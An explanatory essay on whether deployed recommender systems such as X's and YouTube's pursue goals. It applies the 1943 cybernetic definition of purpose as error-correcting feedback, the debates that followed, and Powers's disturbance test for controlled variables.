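# Goal-directedness as feedback control, applied to deployed recommender systems

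## Recommender systems, feedback and the question of goals

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items (posts, videos, products) for each user. Recommender systems produce YouTube's home page, X's For You timeline and Amazon's product suggestions, and unlike search engines they can work without a query. Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, formally defines the task as returning a ranked list, given a user, a time, the record of interactions between users and items up to then, and any conditions on which items are eligible. Shops and booking sites judge the list by purchases and revenue, while video, music and news services judge it by clicks, watch time and other signs of consumption.

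People who talk about these systems, including some who build them, often describe them as if they had purposes. They say that the feed "wants" to keep its users watching, or that the algorithm "tries" to provoke them. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, which draws on an interview with the engineering director Cristos Goodrow, says of the algorithm that YouTube's engineers were "telling it to maximize clicks" and that it counted a frustrated viewer's clicks "as an accomplishment".

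When people say that a recommender system wants something, they may be describing it literally or using a figure of speech. Saying that water wants to run downhill is a figure of speech, but the answer is less obvious for a recommender because engineers built it with some metric in mind. One way to decide is to check whether the system changes its actions to restore the outcome it supposedly wants when something interferes with that outcome. Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow treated this kind of correction as the mark of purpose in 1943, and their idea requires no assumption about feelings or consciousness. Applying it to a feed requires some knowledge of how the system works and a few terms from control engineering.

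### From the catalogue to the feed

By the 2010s the largest platforms held hundreds of millions of items, too many for one model to examine on every visit. Platforms therefore use one stage to retrieve a manageable set of candidates and a second to rank them (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, *Agentic AI*, 2026).

X has published much of its code, which makes its recommender unusually easy to study in detail. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) follows a post through the 2025 version. When a user opens the For You timeline, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, partly from accounts the user follows and partly from other accounts whose posts seem to match the user's interests. It drops posts that are older than 48 hours or that the user has already seen. For each remaining post, a model predicts the probability of 15 kinds of reaction, such as a like, a reply or a repost. The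 software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get a score, which it then adjusts with further multipliers. For example, the default values in the code multiply the score of a reply from an account the user does not follow by 0.75 twice, leaving 0.5625 of the original score. After more filtering, the software puts the ranked posts into the timeline with advertisements and suggestions of accounts to follow.

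The score is S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is a predicted reaction and each w is its weight. Suppose a video service uses weights of 1 for a click, 5 for a like and 0.5 for each minute watched, and two videos are candidates for the top place. The expected minutes are an average over everyone who sees the suggestion, including those who never click.

| | Chance of a click | Chance of a like | Expected minutes | Score |
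|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video A | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| Video B | 0.10 | 0.03 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

Video B scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.03 × 5 + 2.0 × 0.5 = 1.25 and ranks first. If the weights for likes and minutes are set to zero, Video A ranks first instead, with 0.30 to Video B's 0.10, although the predictions for both videos are the same as before.

In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Li and Gao (2026) describe the predictions as a forecast of what users will do and the weights as the platform's judgement of what each reaction is worth. In the 2023 version of X's algorithm, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5, so a predicted reply counted as much as 27 predicted likes. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply's weight to 5.0. Platforms adjust these numbers often, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm.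 What Does It Tell Us?*.

After the feed appears, the platform logs what it showed and how the user reacted, then uses those records as examples to retrain the predictive model. Each feed therefore helps produce the data that shape later feeds. YouTube has said that its system learns every day from more than 80 billion pieces of information.

### Engagement, and a change of objective at YouTube

Engagement means measured user behaviour on a platform: clicks, likes, watch time, return visits. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, add that platforms choose these behaviours because they think them correlated with value to the user, to the platform or to somebody else. (In its own guide to recommendations YouTube uses the word more narrowly, for how long people watch, and files clicks under "appeal" and likes under "satisfaction".)

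The correlation is imperfect. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a study in which researchers surveyed 715 X users about their values and compared the answers with the posts in their feeds. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to reach the For You feed than posts that agreed with them. Surveys are an imperfect guide to what people care about, but the result fits the researchers' explanation that people often react to a post because it angers them.

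A system's objective is the quantity it is trained or built to raise or lower, and YouTube is the best-known case of a company replacing one. In 2011 its recommender favoured views. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man talking about the fight, and then try another video with much the same result. Each click still counted as a success for the system. Business Insider reports that YouTube made watch time the deciding factor on 15 March 2012. Views fell by about 20 per cent at once, while watch time rose. YouTube told video makers that it now favoured videos that lengthened the whole viewing session, and it later extended the change to search.

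Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for YouTube's switch to watch time. One is that watch time was a better sign that viewers had found what they wanted, and the other is that it converted more directly into advertising. Both can be true, and YouTube itself mentioned happier viewers and more revenue for its partners in the same paragraph. YouTube later asked viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, trained a model to predict the ratings of people who had not answered, and began to measure "valued watchtime", which includes only videos with four or five stars. In each case people at the company, not the software, noticed that the old metric no longer tracked what they cared about and decided to replace it.

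### Prediction, trial and planning

Recommenders also differ in how they learn what to show, which affects how far ahead they plan. The most common method, used in the worked example, is to predict the user's reaction to the next batch of items and rank the items by that prediction. Stray and colleagues call such systems "myopic" and wrote in 2022 that most deployed recommenders were of this kind. Many of them use long sequences of past behaviour in sophisticated ways, but they still predict only the user's next reaction.

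Another method learns by trying different options and measuring the results. Suppose a news site has two headlines for one story and shows each to 1,000 readers. The first draws 40 clicks and the second 70. The software now shows the second headline to most readers but keeps showing the first to a small share, in case the early result was luck. Computer scientists call this a bandit method, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler choosing among several machines has the same problem, because every pull on a doubtful machine uses up a pull that could have gone to the best one so far. A bandit gathers its own evidence, whereas a plain predictor depends on whatever earlier systems showed. The standard form still counts only the immediate reward.

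Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, in which a system can learn to give up reward now for more later. For example, one video might yield 10 minutes of viewing today but leave the user bored, so that the next two days bring 4 minutes each. Another might yield 6 minutes today and 9 on each of the next two days. A myopic system, which counts only today's viewing, picks the first video. A system that adds up all three days picks the second, by 24 minutes to 18. In practice designers usually discount later rewards. If each day counts for nine tenths of the day before, the totals are about 21.4 and 16.8, and the system still picks the second video.

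The system chooses that second video for its effect on the user's later viewing, which is why reinforcement learning figures so heavily in worries about manipulation. Reinforcement learning is also hard to do well. Stray and colleagues note that such systems often have to learn from records that a different recommender produced, and that users may take three to six months to adapt fully to a change. An objective can also cover more than the next click without reinforcement learning. Engineers could train an ordinary predictor to forecast the length of a viewing session, so YouTube's interest in whole sessions does not by itself show that its system planned ahead.

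### Feedback in a thermostat

"Feedback" has a more exact meaning in control engineering than in everyday speech, and a thermostat illustrates it. The temperature set on the dial, say 20 degrees, is the reference value. A sensor measures the air at 16 degrees. The difference of 4 degrees is the error, which causes the heater to turn on. As the room warms, the sensor measures again, and the heating decreases as the error shrinks. If the heater removes half of the error every hour, the error falls from 4 degrees to 2, then 1, then 0.5.

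Then somebody opens a window. The cold air is a disturbance, an outside influence that would change the temperature if nothing opposed it. As the room cools, the error grows and the heater's output rises. An onlooker who knew nothing about the wiring would see the heater's output change a lot with the weather while the room's temperature changed little.

Negative feedback is a loop in which a system measures its distance from a goal and acts on that measurement to reduce the distance. "Negative" refers to the direction of the correction, not to disapproval. Platforms also use the phrase for a user's click on "not interested", which is only a signal and may or may not be part of such a loop.

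In positive feedback, a change causes more change in the same direction. If the thermostat were wired backwards, so that it cooled a room that was already too cold, the same starting error might grow from 4 to 6, 9 and then 13.5. A microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker howls for this reason. Similarly, a video that gains recommendations because it is popular can grow more popular. Positive feedback can change a quantity greatly without steering it towards any particular level, so a steep rise in watch time is, by itself, weak evidence that something is aiming at watch time.

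Some parts of the thermostat have clear counterparts in a recommender. The logs correspond to the sensor, and the ranking is the action. The dial is harder to match, because nothing in a weighted score corresponds to "20 degrees". The recommender ranks items with higher scores above items with lower ones.

### Objectives and goals

A thermostat set to 20 degrees has a reference value, but it cannot heat the room if the heater is not connected. Recommenders have a similar gap between the objective that engineers wrote and a goal that shows in behaviour, meaning an outcome that the system's actions produce and keep producing when circumstances change.

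Bekavac and Mayer found a good deal of code at X that no longer runs. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of "Blue-verified" authors by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. In the 2025 version, those boosts are either gone or in parts of the code that no longer run. The leftover lines could mislead readers, because X no longer promotes these accounts by a fixed multiple, although verification is still an input to the ranking model, with a weight that outsiders cannot see. The same version lists 30 ranking weights, all with a default of zero because X sets the real values elsewhere, so the code shows which reactions the system predicts but not which of them it rewards.

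Besides the new weights, X released code in August 2026 that affects the visibility of posts. *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the stated aim was to let people check whether the platform limits their reach. But even a complete and current list of weights would establish only the objective. In a myopic recommender, the part that learns is trained to make accurate forecasts, not to raise engagement, so a forecast that nobody will watch a video succeeds if nobody watches it. The software favours engagement only afterwards, when it sorts items by their scores.

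The weights can also mislead about what a system pursues. In 2023, a post could climb X's ranking on likes alone, even though the weights of 13.5 for replies and 0.5 for likes might suggest that the system pursued conversation. The score is a sum, so a 54 per cent chance of a like adds as much as a 2 per cent chance of a reply. Li and Gao rebuilt the ranking in a simulation calibrated on posts about the 2024 US election. Changing the weights did little to narrow the gap in exposure between low-credibility and high-credibility sources, and could widen it. A rule that held back posts with few predicted replies and quotes worked better, cutting the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8 per cent at its stricter settings. The simulation cannot show what would happen on the live platform, but it illustrates how poorly the size of a weight predicts the whole system's effects.

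It can also be hard to tell from a recommender's behaviour whether it is pursuing a goal. An outsider studying YouTube in 2011 would have seen it promote videos with misleading thumbnails. This is equally consistent with a system that pursues clicks by any available means and one with a fixed tendency to promote a certain style of picture, left over from past data in which such pictures did well. Both produce the same feed while the thumbnails keep drawing clicks. If viewers learned to ignore them, the system pursuing clicks would switch to other videos that people do click on, while the one with the fixed tendency would keep promoting the same pictures.

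## The 1943 definition of purpose as error correction

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to help gunners hit aircraft. A shell takes time to arrive, so the device had to use tracking data to predict where the aircraft would be when it did. The project failed, but Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, describes it as the source of Wiener's idea that purposeful systems act to reduce the gap between the current state and an intended one. For the gunners, that gap was the distance between the aircraft and the exploding shells.

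Wiener and Bigelow worked the idea out with Arturo Rosenblueth, a physiologist, in a seven-page essay, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). They wanted to describe machines, animals and people in the same terms. Self-correcting machines were already very old. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback, begins with a water clock that Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic, built in Alexandria in the third century BC. It goes on to the governor that James Watt added to the steam engine in 1788, in which two spinning balls swing outwards as the engine speeds up and partly close the steam valve.

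### From behaviour to purpose

Rosenblueth and colleagues begin by choosing to study an object only through its output, meaning any change it produces in its surroundings, and its input, meaning any outside event that changes the object. They call this approach "behavioristic". Because it leaves out how the object works inside, they can put a torpedo and a cat in the same class although the two have almost no parts in common.

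"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines behaviour as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. That covers nearly everything, so the paper narrows it down through a series of divisions, the first based on energy. In active behaviour, the object supplies the energy of its output, perhaps from a store that something else filled earlier. In passive behaviour, the energy comes from outside, as it does for a thrown object. Even skilled behaviour can be passive, such as a bird's soaring flight, because the bird only controls energy that stays outside it.

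"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" then divides active behaviour into purposeful and purposeless (random). Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event, such as a torpedo hitting a ship.

Rosenblueth and colleagues disagree with writers who had held that every machine is purposeful because people build it for a purpose. People design a roulette wheel to behave without purpose. They build clocks for a reason, and a clock's motion is orderly, but it does not head for any particular final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not intrinsic to how a gun performs. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful because it steers itself. Engineers had coined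 the word "servomechanism" for such machines.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rests its definition of purpose on a weak phrase, "may be interpreted", and defends the concept by pointing to voluntary action. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to the mouth, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. The paper argues that the purpose of such an act is a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. This may well be true, but it fits badly with the paper's method, because it appeals to what people are aware of and to what happens in their nerves. The paper concedes that its definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but argues that the concept is useful enough to keep.

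### Feedback and prediction

The essay gets most of its precision from the next division, between purposeful behaviour with feedback and without it. "Feedback" here means negative feedback, in which the object's distance from a relatively specific goal controls what it does. The essay sets aside engineers' broader use of the word for any output that returns to a machine as input.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call purposeful behaviour of this kind "teleological". Teleology, the explanation of things by their ends, had a poor reputation among scientists because it seemed to require a later event to cause an earlier one, as if the future explosion drew the torpedo towards the ship. Negative feedback removes this difficulty. The torpedo's present error turns its rudder, the turn changes the error, and the new error turns the rudder again. Every cause comes before its effect, and the whole process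 can be deterministic.

The last division concerns prediction. An amoeba follows the source it reacts to, and nothing suggests that it predicts where a moving source will be next. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. If the mouse runs at two metres a second and the cat needs three seconds to reach it, the cat should aim six metres ahead of where the mouse is now. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls this first-order prediction, since the cat foresees only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target requires second-order prediction, because the thrower must also foresee the stone's path, and using a sling or a bow requires a higher order still. An animal's senses also limit what it can predict. The paper suggests that a bloodhound following a trail does not predict, because scent gives it information about distance but not about time.

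Rosenblueth and colleagues use "prediction" more narrowly than designers of recommender systems do. For them, prediction is a refinement of behaviour that error already controls. A model that forecasts whether a user will click a video fits this description only if the forecast is part of a system that corrects errors.

### Purpose without feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues write that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but in the same paragraph they describe purposeful behaviour that has no feedback. In one example, a frog strikes at a fly, or a snake at a frog, so fast that nerve impulses probably could not travel from the eye to the muscles in time to alter the movement. In another, a machine is set to hit a shining object although it cannot detect light.

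Timing resolves part of the problem. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" says purposeful behaviour requires feedback because some signals from the goal have to direct the behaviour "at some time". The frog meets this condition because it sees the fly before it strikes. The paper classes the strike as behaviour without feedback because no signal from the fly changes it while it is under way. If the fly sits 5 centimetres away and moves back 2 centimetres just after the strike begins, the frog misses by 2 centimetres and cannot correct that strike. If the frog then looks again and strikes further, its error has corrected its behaviour over two strikes instead of one. Similarly, an ordinary anti-aircraft shell does not change course when the aircraft turns, but a crew that sees the shell burst too low can aim the next one higher.

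Whether an animal's behaviour has feedback can depend on how long a stretch of it the observer considers. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" does not specify how long that should be, and its examples are not quite consistent. It classes throwing a stone as predictive behaviour, which it treats as a type of feedback behaviour, yet the thrower cannot redirect the stone after letting go. The length of the stretch also matters for recommenders, because a user's reactions cannot reorder a batch of posts that the software has already delivered, although they may affect the next batch.

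The machine that cannot detect light is harder to explain, because the signal from the shining object reached only the person who aimed it. If that makes the machine purposeful, then a gun clamped in a vice and pointed at a lamp is too, and the essay has already ruled out the gun. It would be more consistent to attribute the purpose to the person and the machine together. This is relevant to companies such as YouTube, where people noticed that the recommender's metric had gone wrong and replaced it.

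### A worked example

The arithmetic of error correction is short. Let *x* be the present value of some quantity and *r* the reference value. At each step the system moves *x* by *k* times the error:

new *x* = *x* + *k*(*r* − *x*)

Subtracting both sides from *r* shows what happens to the error itself:

new error = (1 − *k*) × old error

With a reference of 20, a starting value of 15 and *k* = 0.5, the value rises to 17.5 and then 18.75, and the error halves each time. The same rule behaves quite differently with other values of *k*.

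| *k* | Error at successive steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 | Approaches the reference smoothly |
| 1 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | Arrives in one step |
| 1.5 | 5, −2.5, 1.25, −0.625 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 5, −5, 5, −5 | Swings back and forth without end |
| 2.2 | 5, −6, 7.2, −8.64 | Swings more and more widely |
| −0.5 | 5, 7.5, 11.25, 16.875 | Moves steadily away |

The bottom row shows positive feedback, as in the thermostat wired backwards. In the row for *k* = 2.2, the value goes from 15 to 26, then 12.8, then 28.64. Each correction moves the value towards 20 but overshoots so far that it ends up further from 20 than before.

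"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" describes a machine that overcorrects as it chases a moving light. When the light moves, the machine swings too far, receives a stronger signal to turn back, swings too far the other way, and eventually misses. In real machines, the cause is often delay. A late correction can push a swing further in the direction it is already going, which is why the paper describes poorly damped feedback as becoming positive at certain frequencies of oscillation.

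"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" compares the machine with a patient who has a diseased cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The patient shows no obvious disorder at rest. But when the patient lifts a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as the glass nears the mouth, until the water spills. The paper tentatively suggests that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

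The patient obviously means to drink, but an observer who judged purpose by success would have to deny this. The 1943 account avoids this problem by judging purpose by what controls the movement, not by whether the movement succeeds. However, this makes the observer's job harder, because a quantity that swings wildly could come from a system that overcorrects its errors or from one that doesn't correct them at all.

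### Taylor's objections

The essay became better known after Wiener published *Cybernetics* in 1948. The October 1950 issue of *Philosophy of Science* carried a detailed criticism of the essay by the philosopher Richard Taylor, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder.

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, argued that the definitions cover far too much. If behaviour is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, then a lamp post "behaves" whenever traffic passes it. This objection is weak because the lamp post supplies no energy, so the division between active and passive behaviour excludes it.

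The complaint about "may be interpreted" is more serious. Almost any process ends somewhere, and an observer can interpret wherever it ends as its goal. Even the clock, which was supposed to have no final condition, runs down and stops if nobody rewinds it. A wound clock is also active, because it has its own store of energy, so an observer could interpret stopping as its goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues would presumably answer that the clock does not "strive" to stop, to use their word, but their definition was meant to decide whether something strives.

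The word "correlation" does not help either. Taylor points out that "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" uses it once and never defines it, and that in ordinary usage it means only that two things are related to each other. The hands of a clock are correlated in this sense.

Taylor also imagined a torpedo that a ship pulls in by a cable fixed to the torpedo's nose. If a wave knocks the torpedo sideways, the cable pulls it straight again, and it eventually reaches the ship. Taylor argued that this torpedo would count as teleological by the 1943 definition. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" has a good answer to this case, because the ship supplies the energy and the torpedo's motion is therefore passive. But that answer no longer works if the winch and its motor are inside the torpedo, because the torpedo then hauls itself along the cable with its own energy.

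A cup of hot coffee shows the difficulty more plainly. Suppose the coffee is at 80 degrees in a room at 20 and loses a tenth of the difference every minute. Its temperature goes from 80 to 74 to 68.6, following the same rule as the worked example, with a reference of 20 and *k* = 0.1. The coffee is active because it gives off its own stored heat. It approaches a definite relation to something else, the same temperature as the room, and the remaining gap controls how fast it cools. Yet hardly anybody would say that the coffee is trying to reach 20 degrees.

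A thermostat has a sensor whose reading operates a heater, whereas the coffee seems to receive no signal about the gap and simply loses heat. But this difference is inside the two things, and the 1943 method excludes statements about what is inside. From a plot of temperatures alone, nobody could distinguish the coffee from a machine that uses a sensor and a program to cool itself along the same curve. An observer would at least have to interfere, for example by changing the temperature of the room.

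### The car and the man

Rosenblueth and Wiener wrote *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* in reply to Taylor, who had attacked their definition of behaviour, their treatment of vagueness, their use of "correlation" and their claim that a system may reach a final condition. They open by remarking, somewhat wearily, that little in their original paper seems to have escaped his criticism.

*The Engineering of Purpose* quotes Rosenblueth and Wiener's best-known argument, an example in which a car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down. They ask what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver. Either car would turn left when the man dodged left and speed up when he ran, so someone watching would describe both in the same way.

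The example counters the view that a purpose must involve a human being. It helps less with the problem of interpretation, because Rosenblueth and Wiener state the car's purpose at the start. Suppose that another car has equipment that keeps it two metres behind the man, as an escort. While both cars are still catching up with him, they may move identically. Someone watching from the window could then see that both cars were following the man, but not for what purpose, until the gap closed to two metres and the escort slowed down while the other car did not.

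In a rejoinder, Taylor concedes Rosenblueth and Wiener's complaint that the original criticism offered no positive account of purpose, but denies that this weakens the criticism. Taylor argues that people who identify a machine's goal tend to borrow the purposes of its makers or users without saying so, whereas an agent does not usually have to watch its own behaviour to know its goal. In Taylor's own account, an agent has a purpose when it wants something to happen and believes, perhaps without ever thinking about it, that its actions will bring this about. A person can therefore have a purpose even if they fail to achieve it.

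Taylor also denied that the view was new. He considered it virtually the same as one the philosopher R. B. Perry had defended in 1917, using the thermostat and the steam governor as examples. The comparison between machines and living things has continued long after this exchange. In the doctoral thesis *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) writes that the debate about purpose in living beings has long centred on how far organisms resemble artefacts.

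On Taylor's account, whether a piece of software has a goal depends on whether it has desires and beliefs. That question is no easier to answer, and the 1943 definition was meant to avoid it. Taylor may be right about what people ordinarily mean by "purpose", but there can still be a useful difference between a torpedo that steers by correcting its error and a shell that does not, whatever that difference is called.

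### What counts as feedback

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, observed that the 1950 critics of the 1943 essay had aimed mainly at its "black box" behaviourism and its use of the word "teleological". Both the critics and the people they criticised had accepted the concept of feedback more or less on intuition. Wimsatt thought that so basic a concept deserved closer attention.

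Citing *Cybernetics*, Taylor paraphrases negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on the object, indirectly, to oppose whatever it is doing. Taylor presents this as the same idea as control by the margin of error, but it is broader. A fire in a sealed room uses up the oxygen and dies down, so its effects oppose what it is doing, even though it has no goal. The 1943 definition excludes the fire because it requires an error relative to a specific goal.

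That wording, however, is circular if used to discover goals, because an observer must already know the goal to measure an error. If the observer can choose any goal, almost any steady approach to anything can be described as a shrinking error, as with the coffee.

The circularity is easier to avoid when the reference value is stored in the machine. *The Things We Do*, the book that contains the chapter on feedback, uses a car's cruise control as an example. When the driver presses a button at 65 miles per hour, that speed becomes the system's goal. An engineer could find the stored setting, change it to 55, and watch the car slow down, without having to infer the goal from the car's behavior. But this requires opening the machine, which goes beyond studying only its inputs and outputs.

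Roughly, the 1943 proposal survives the criticism as a sound explanation of how a machine can steer towards something without desires or causes that run backwards in time. None of Taylor's examples undermines that explanation. The proposal fails as a way of recognising purpose from the outside, because a passive observer can find too many goals that fit the same record. Anyone who applies it to a recommender therefore has to identify the goal by examining the code or interfering with the system, rather than inferring it from the record it is supposed to explain.

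The strict version of the definition, the one with feedback, still sets some definite conditions. It does not require prediction, and it does not require success. A candidate has to meet the following:

1. There is a boundary between the system and its surroundings, so that an observer can tell its inputs from its outputs.
2. The system supplies the energy for its own output. Every running computer meets this condition, so it will not separate one recommender from another.
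3. There is a relatively specific goal, which an observer can state as a final condition in relation to some other object or event. A system that pushes a number as high as it can has no obvious final condition.
4. Signals from the goal reach the system in the course of the behaviour, over a period that the observer has fixed in advance.
5. Those signals change what the system does according to the size and direction of the error, and the change opposes the error.

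## Testing for a goal by disturbing the system

Several goals usually fit a system's observed behaviour, and even cooling coffee can seem to aim for room temperature. Philosophers and scientists who wanted to keep the 1943 idea of purpose as error correction therefore proposed several criteria for goal-directedness based on how a system would behave in different circumstances. The control theorist William Powers later turned this idea into a practical test, in which an experimenter disturbs a quantity and checks whether the system counteracts the disturbance.

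### Criteria based on other circumstances

The theoretical biologist Gerd Sommerhoff introduced directive correlation in 1950. An action and an event are directively correlated if some earlier circumstance influences both, and if, over a range of such circumstances, the action would have varied with the event so as to bring about the same result. When a frog strikes at a fly, the fly's landing place determines both where the fly is and where the tongue goes. If the fly had landed 2 centimetres further left, the tongue would have gone 2 centimetres further left, and the frog would still have caught it. Directive correlation avoids the problem that the frog posed for the 1943 essay, because it requires only that the strike fit the fly's position, whether or not a signal corrects the strike on the way.

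Conant and Ashby, who set out to prove that a regulator needs a model of what it regulates, regard Sommerhoff's approach to regulation as perhaps the most general. It has five components: the possible outcomes, the good outcomes, the disturbances, their effects on the rest of the system, and the regulator's actions.

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite made plasticity the main criterion for goal-directedness. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls a system plastic with respect to an outcome if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, gives an example from the psychologist Edward Tolman. A rat that ran through a maze to a box of food would swim to the same box when the maze was flooded, even though swimming requires different movements.

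The philosopher Ernest Nagel called a system "directively organized" towards a state if its parts compensate for one another to maintain that state. When a change in one part would by itself take the system out of the state, other parts change to restore it, and they do so for a range of such changes. Nagel's standard example is the water content of mammals' blood, which is about 90 per cent. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* explains that the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When an animal drinks, the kidneys remove more water and the muscles release less. The opposite happens when it sweats.

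The biologist Daniel McShea pairs plasticity with persistence. *Four false dichotomies in the study of teleology* (McShea and Babcock, 2024) defines persistence as the ability to return to a path towards a goal after being pushed off it. A bacterium swimming towards food constantly veers off course, partly because of the water's resistance and partly because it steers badly, but it recovers and on average keeps moving towards the food. It is also plastic, because it can start from anywhere in the region where the concentration of food rises. A thrown ball is not persistent, because it does not return to its path after a gust of wind. An entity can also be plastic without being persistent. For example, a train that can reach the terminus from any of ten stations is modestly plastic, but it is not persistent if a fallen tree stops it for good.

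McShea and Babcock explain both abilities by a large "field" that surrounds the moving thing and can guide it wherever it strays. A homing torpedo, for example, follows the sound that spreads out from a ship. A dung beetle uses the Milky Way to keep a straight line over rough ground as it rolls its ball away from the dung pile. If this explanation is right, an experimenter should be able to abolish the persistence by removing the field, or redirect it by moving the field.

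The psychiatrist Ross Ashby was interested in systems that can also change how they correct errors. An ultrastable system handles ordinary disturbances by a fixed rule, but if certain essential variables leave their safe limits, it keeps changing the rule until those variables stay within the limits. In a lecture, Di Paolo (2006) describes such a system as a regulator for one type of disturbance that can reorganise itself to cope with a second type. Ashby's example was the homeostat, a machine made of four electromagnetic units that an experimenter could connect in different ways. Di Paolo also built a light-seeking robot that adapted after an experimenter swapped its left and right vision.

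Suppose the backwards thermostat, whose correction factor *k* is −0.5, has a safe error limit of 8 degrees, and its error has grown to 9. If it were ultrastable, it would now try another value of *k* at random. If it picks 2.2, the error becomes −10.8, which is also outside the limit, so it tries again. If it then picks 0.5, the error shrinks to −5.4, −2.7 and −1.35, and the thermostat keeps that value.

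### The test for the controlled variable

Powers (1978), in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems*, argued that control systems control what they sense rather than what they do. A thermostat, for example, controls the temperature at its sensor, not the output of its heater. A controlled variable is a quantity that a system protects from disturbances by varying its own actions. Powers's method for finding one goes roughly as follows:

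1. Guess which variable the system controls, such as the temperature of a room.
2. Apply a disturbance that would change the variable if nothing opposed it, for example by opening a window.
3. Calculate how much the variable would change without any control.
4. Measure how much it actually changes, and compare the two figures.
5. If it changes much less than expected, find the action that opposed the disturbance, and check that the system senses the variable.
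6. Repeat the test with rival guesses.

Suppose that a quantity starts at its reference value *r*, and that a disturbance pushes it down by 1 at each step. If nothing opposes the push, the quantity falls by 10 in ten steps. Now suppose that a system corrects half of the error at each step:

new *x* = *x* + 0.5(*r* − *x*) − 1

| Step | Change from *r* without control | Change from *r* with control | Correction made in that step |
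|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −3 | −1.75 | 0.75 |
| 4 | −4 | −1.875 | 0.875 |
| 10 | −10 | −2.00 | 1.00 |

The quantity stops falling when the correction equals the push. The correction is half the error, so it matches a push of 1 when the error is 2, and the quantity settles 2 below its reference value. An experimenter who expected a fall of 10 would see a fall of 2, along with some action that had grown until it cancelled the push. The experimenter can check this explanation by doubling the push, which should double the gap to 4.

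Engineers call the remaining gap "offset". Controlguru's *Do Not Model Disturbance Driven Data for Controller Tuning* shows an offset in the control of a set of draining tanks and treats it as normal for a controller that responds only in proportion to the present error. A controller that also adds up past errors can remove the offset, because even a small error, if it persists, eventually adds up to a large correction.

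Powers applies similar reasoning to an animal that gets food by pressing a lever. Suppose a rat keeps its supply at 2 pellets a minute and has to press 10 times for each pellet, so it presses 20 times a minute. If an experimenter adds 1 free pellet a minute, the rat should slow to 10 presses, and with 2 free pellets it should stop. If each pellet instead takes 20 presses and there is no free food, the rat should speed up to 40. Powers reports that real animals press faster when food takes more presses, and press less when they get free food. Someone who recorded only the presses would see them change a great deal and would miss that the supply of food hardly changed.

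### Choosing between rival guesses

Powers also ran experiments with people. The most useful one had four cursors on a screen, and a separate random signal pushed each cursor up and down. The person had a single handle, which moved cursors 1 and 3 in one direction and 2 and 4 in the other. Powers asked the person to pick one cursor and hold it as steady as possible.

To identify the chosen cursor from the data, Powers calculated how much each cursor would have varied if the handle and the disturbance had nothing to do with each other. The comparison gives a stability factor:

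*S* = 1 − √(expected variance ÷ observed variance)

*S* is 0 if a cursor's variance, a measure of spread, is as large as expected. For a cursor that somebody was controlling, *S* was typically between −4 and −9, so the cursor moved only a fifth to a tenth as much as expected. For the other cursors, *S* ranged from −1 to +1 in short runs and was close to 0 in ten-minute runs. Powers then covered the cursors with strips of cardboard. Covering the controlled cursor ended the control, but covering any of the others made no difference.

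In a further experiment, Powers asked people to hold constant some aspect of the display other than the position of a single cursor. Some kept cursors 1 and 4 level with each other while both wandered up and down. A tester who checked the four cursors one at a time would probably have concluded that the person was controlling nothing. Powers counted at least 16 aspects of the display that a person could control with that one handle, although only one at a time. A tester can use the test to confirm or reject a guess about which aspect the person is controlling, but has to think of the right guess first.

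An observer can also easily mistake a side effect for the controlled variable. In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, Okasha (2022) discusses the philosopher Larry Wright's example of freshwater plankton that change their depth over the day. Wright said that they keep the light around them roughly constant, and that this also keeps their oxygen supply constant, because oxygen normally varies with sunlight. In an ordinary lake, the plankton could be controlling either quantity. With a lamp, an experimenter can change the light without changing the oxygen and see whether the plankton move. Okasha thinks that Wright got some of the biology wrong and that the benefit of the behaviour is probably something like avoiding predators, but the lamp test would still distinguish between control of light and control of oxygen.

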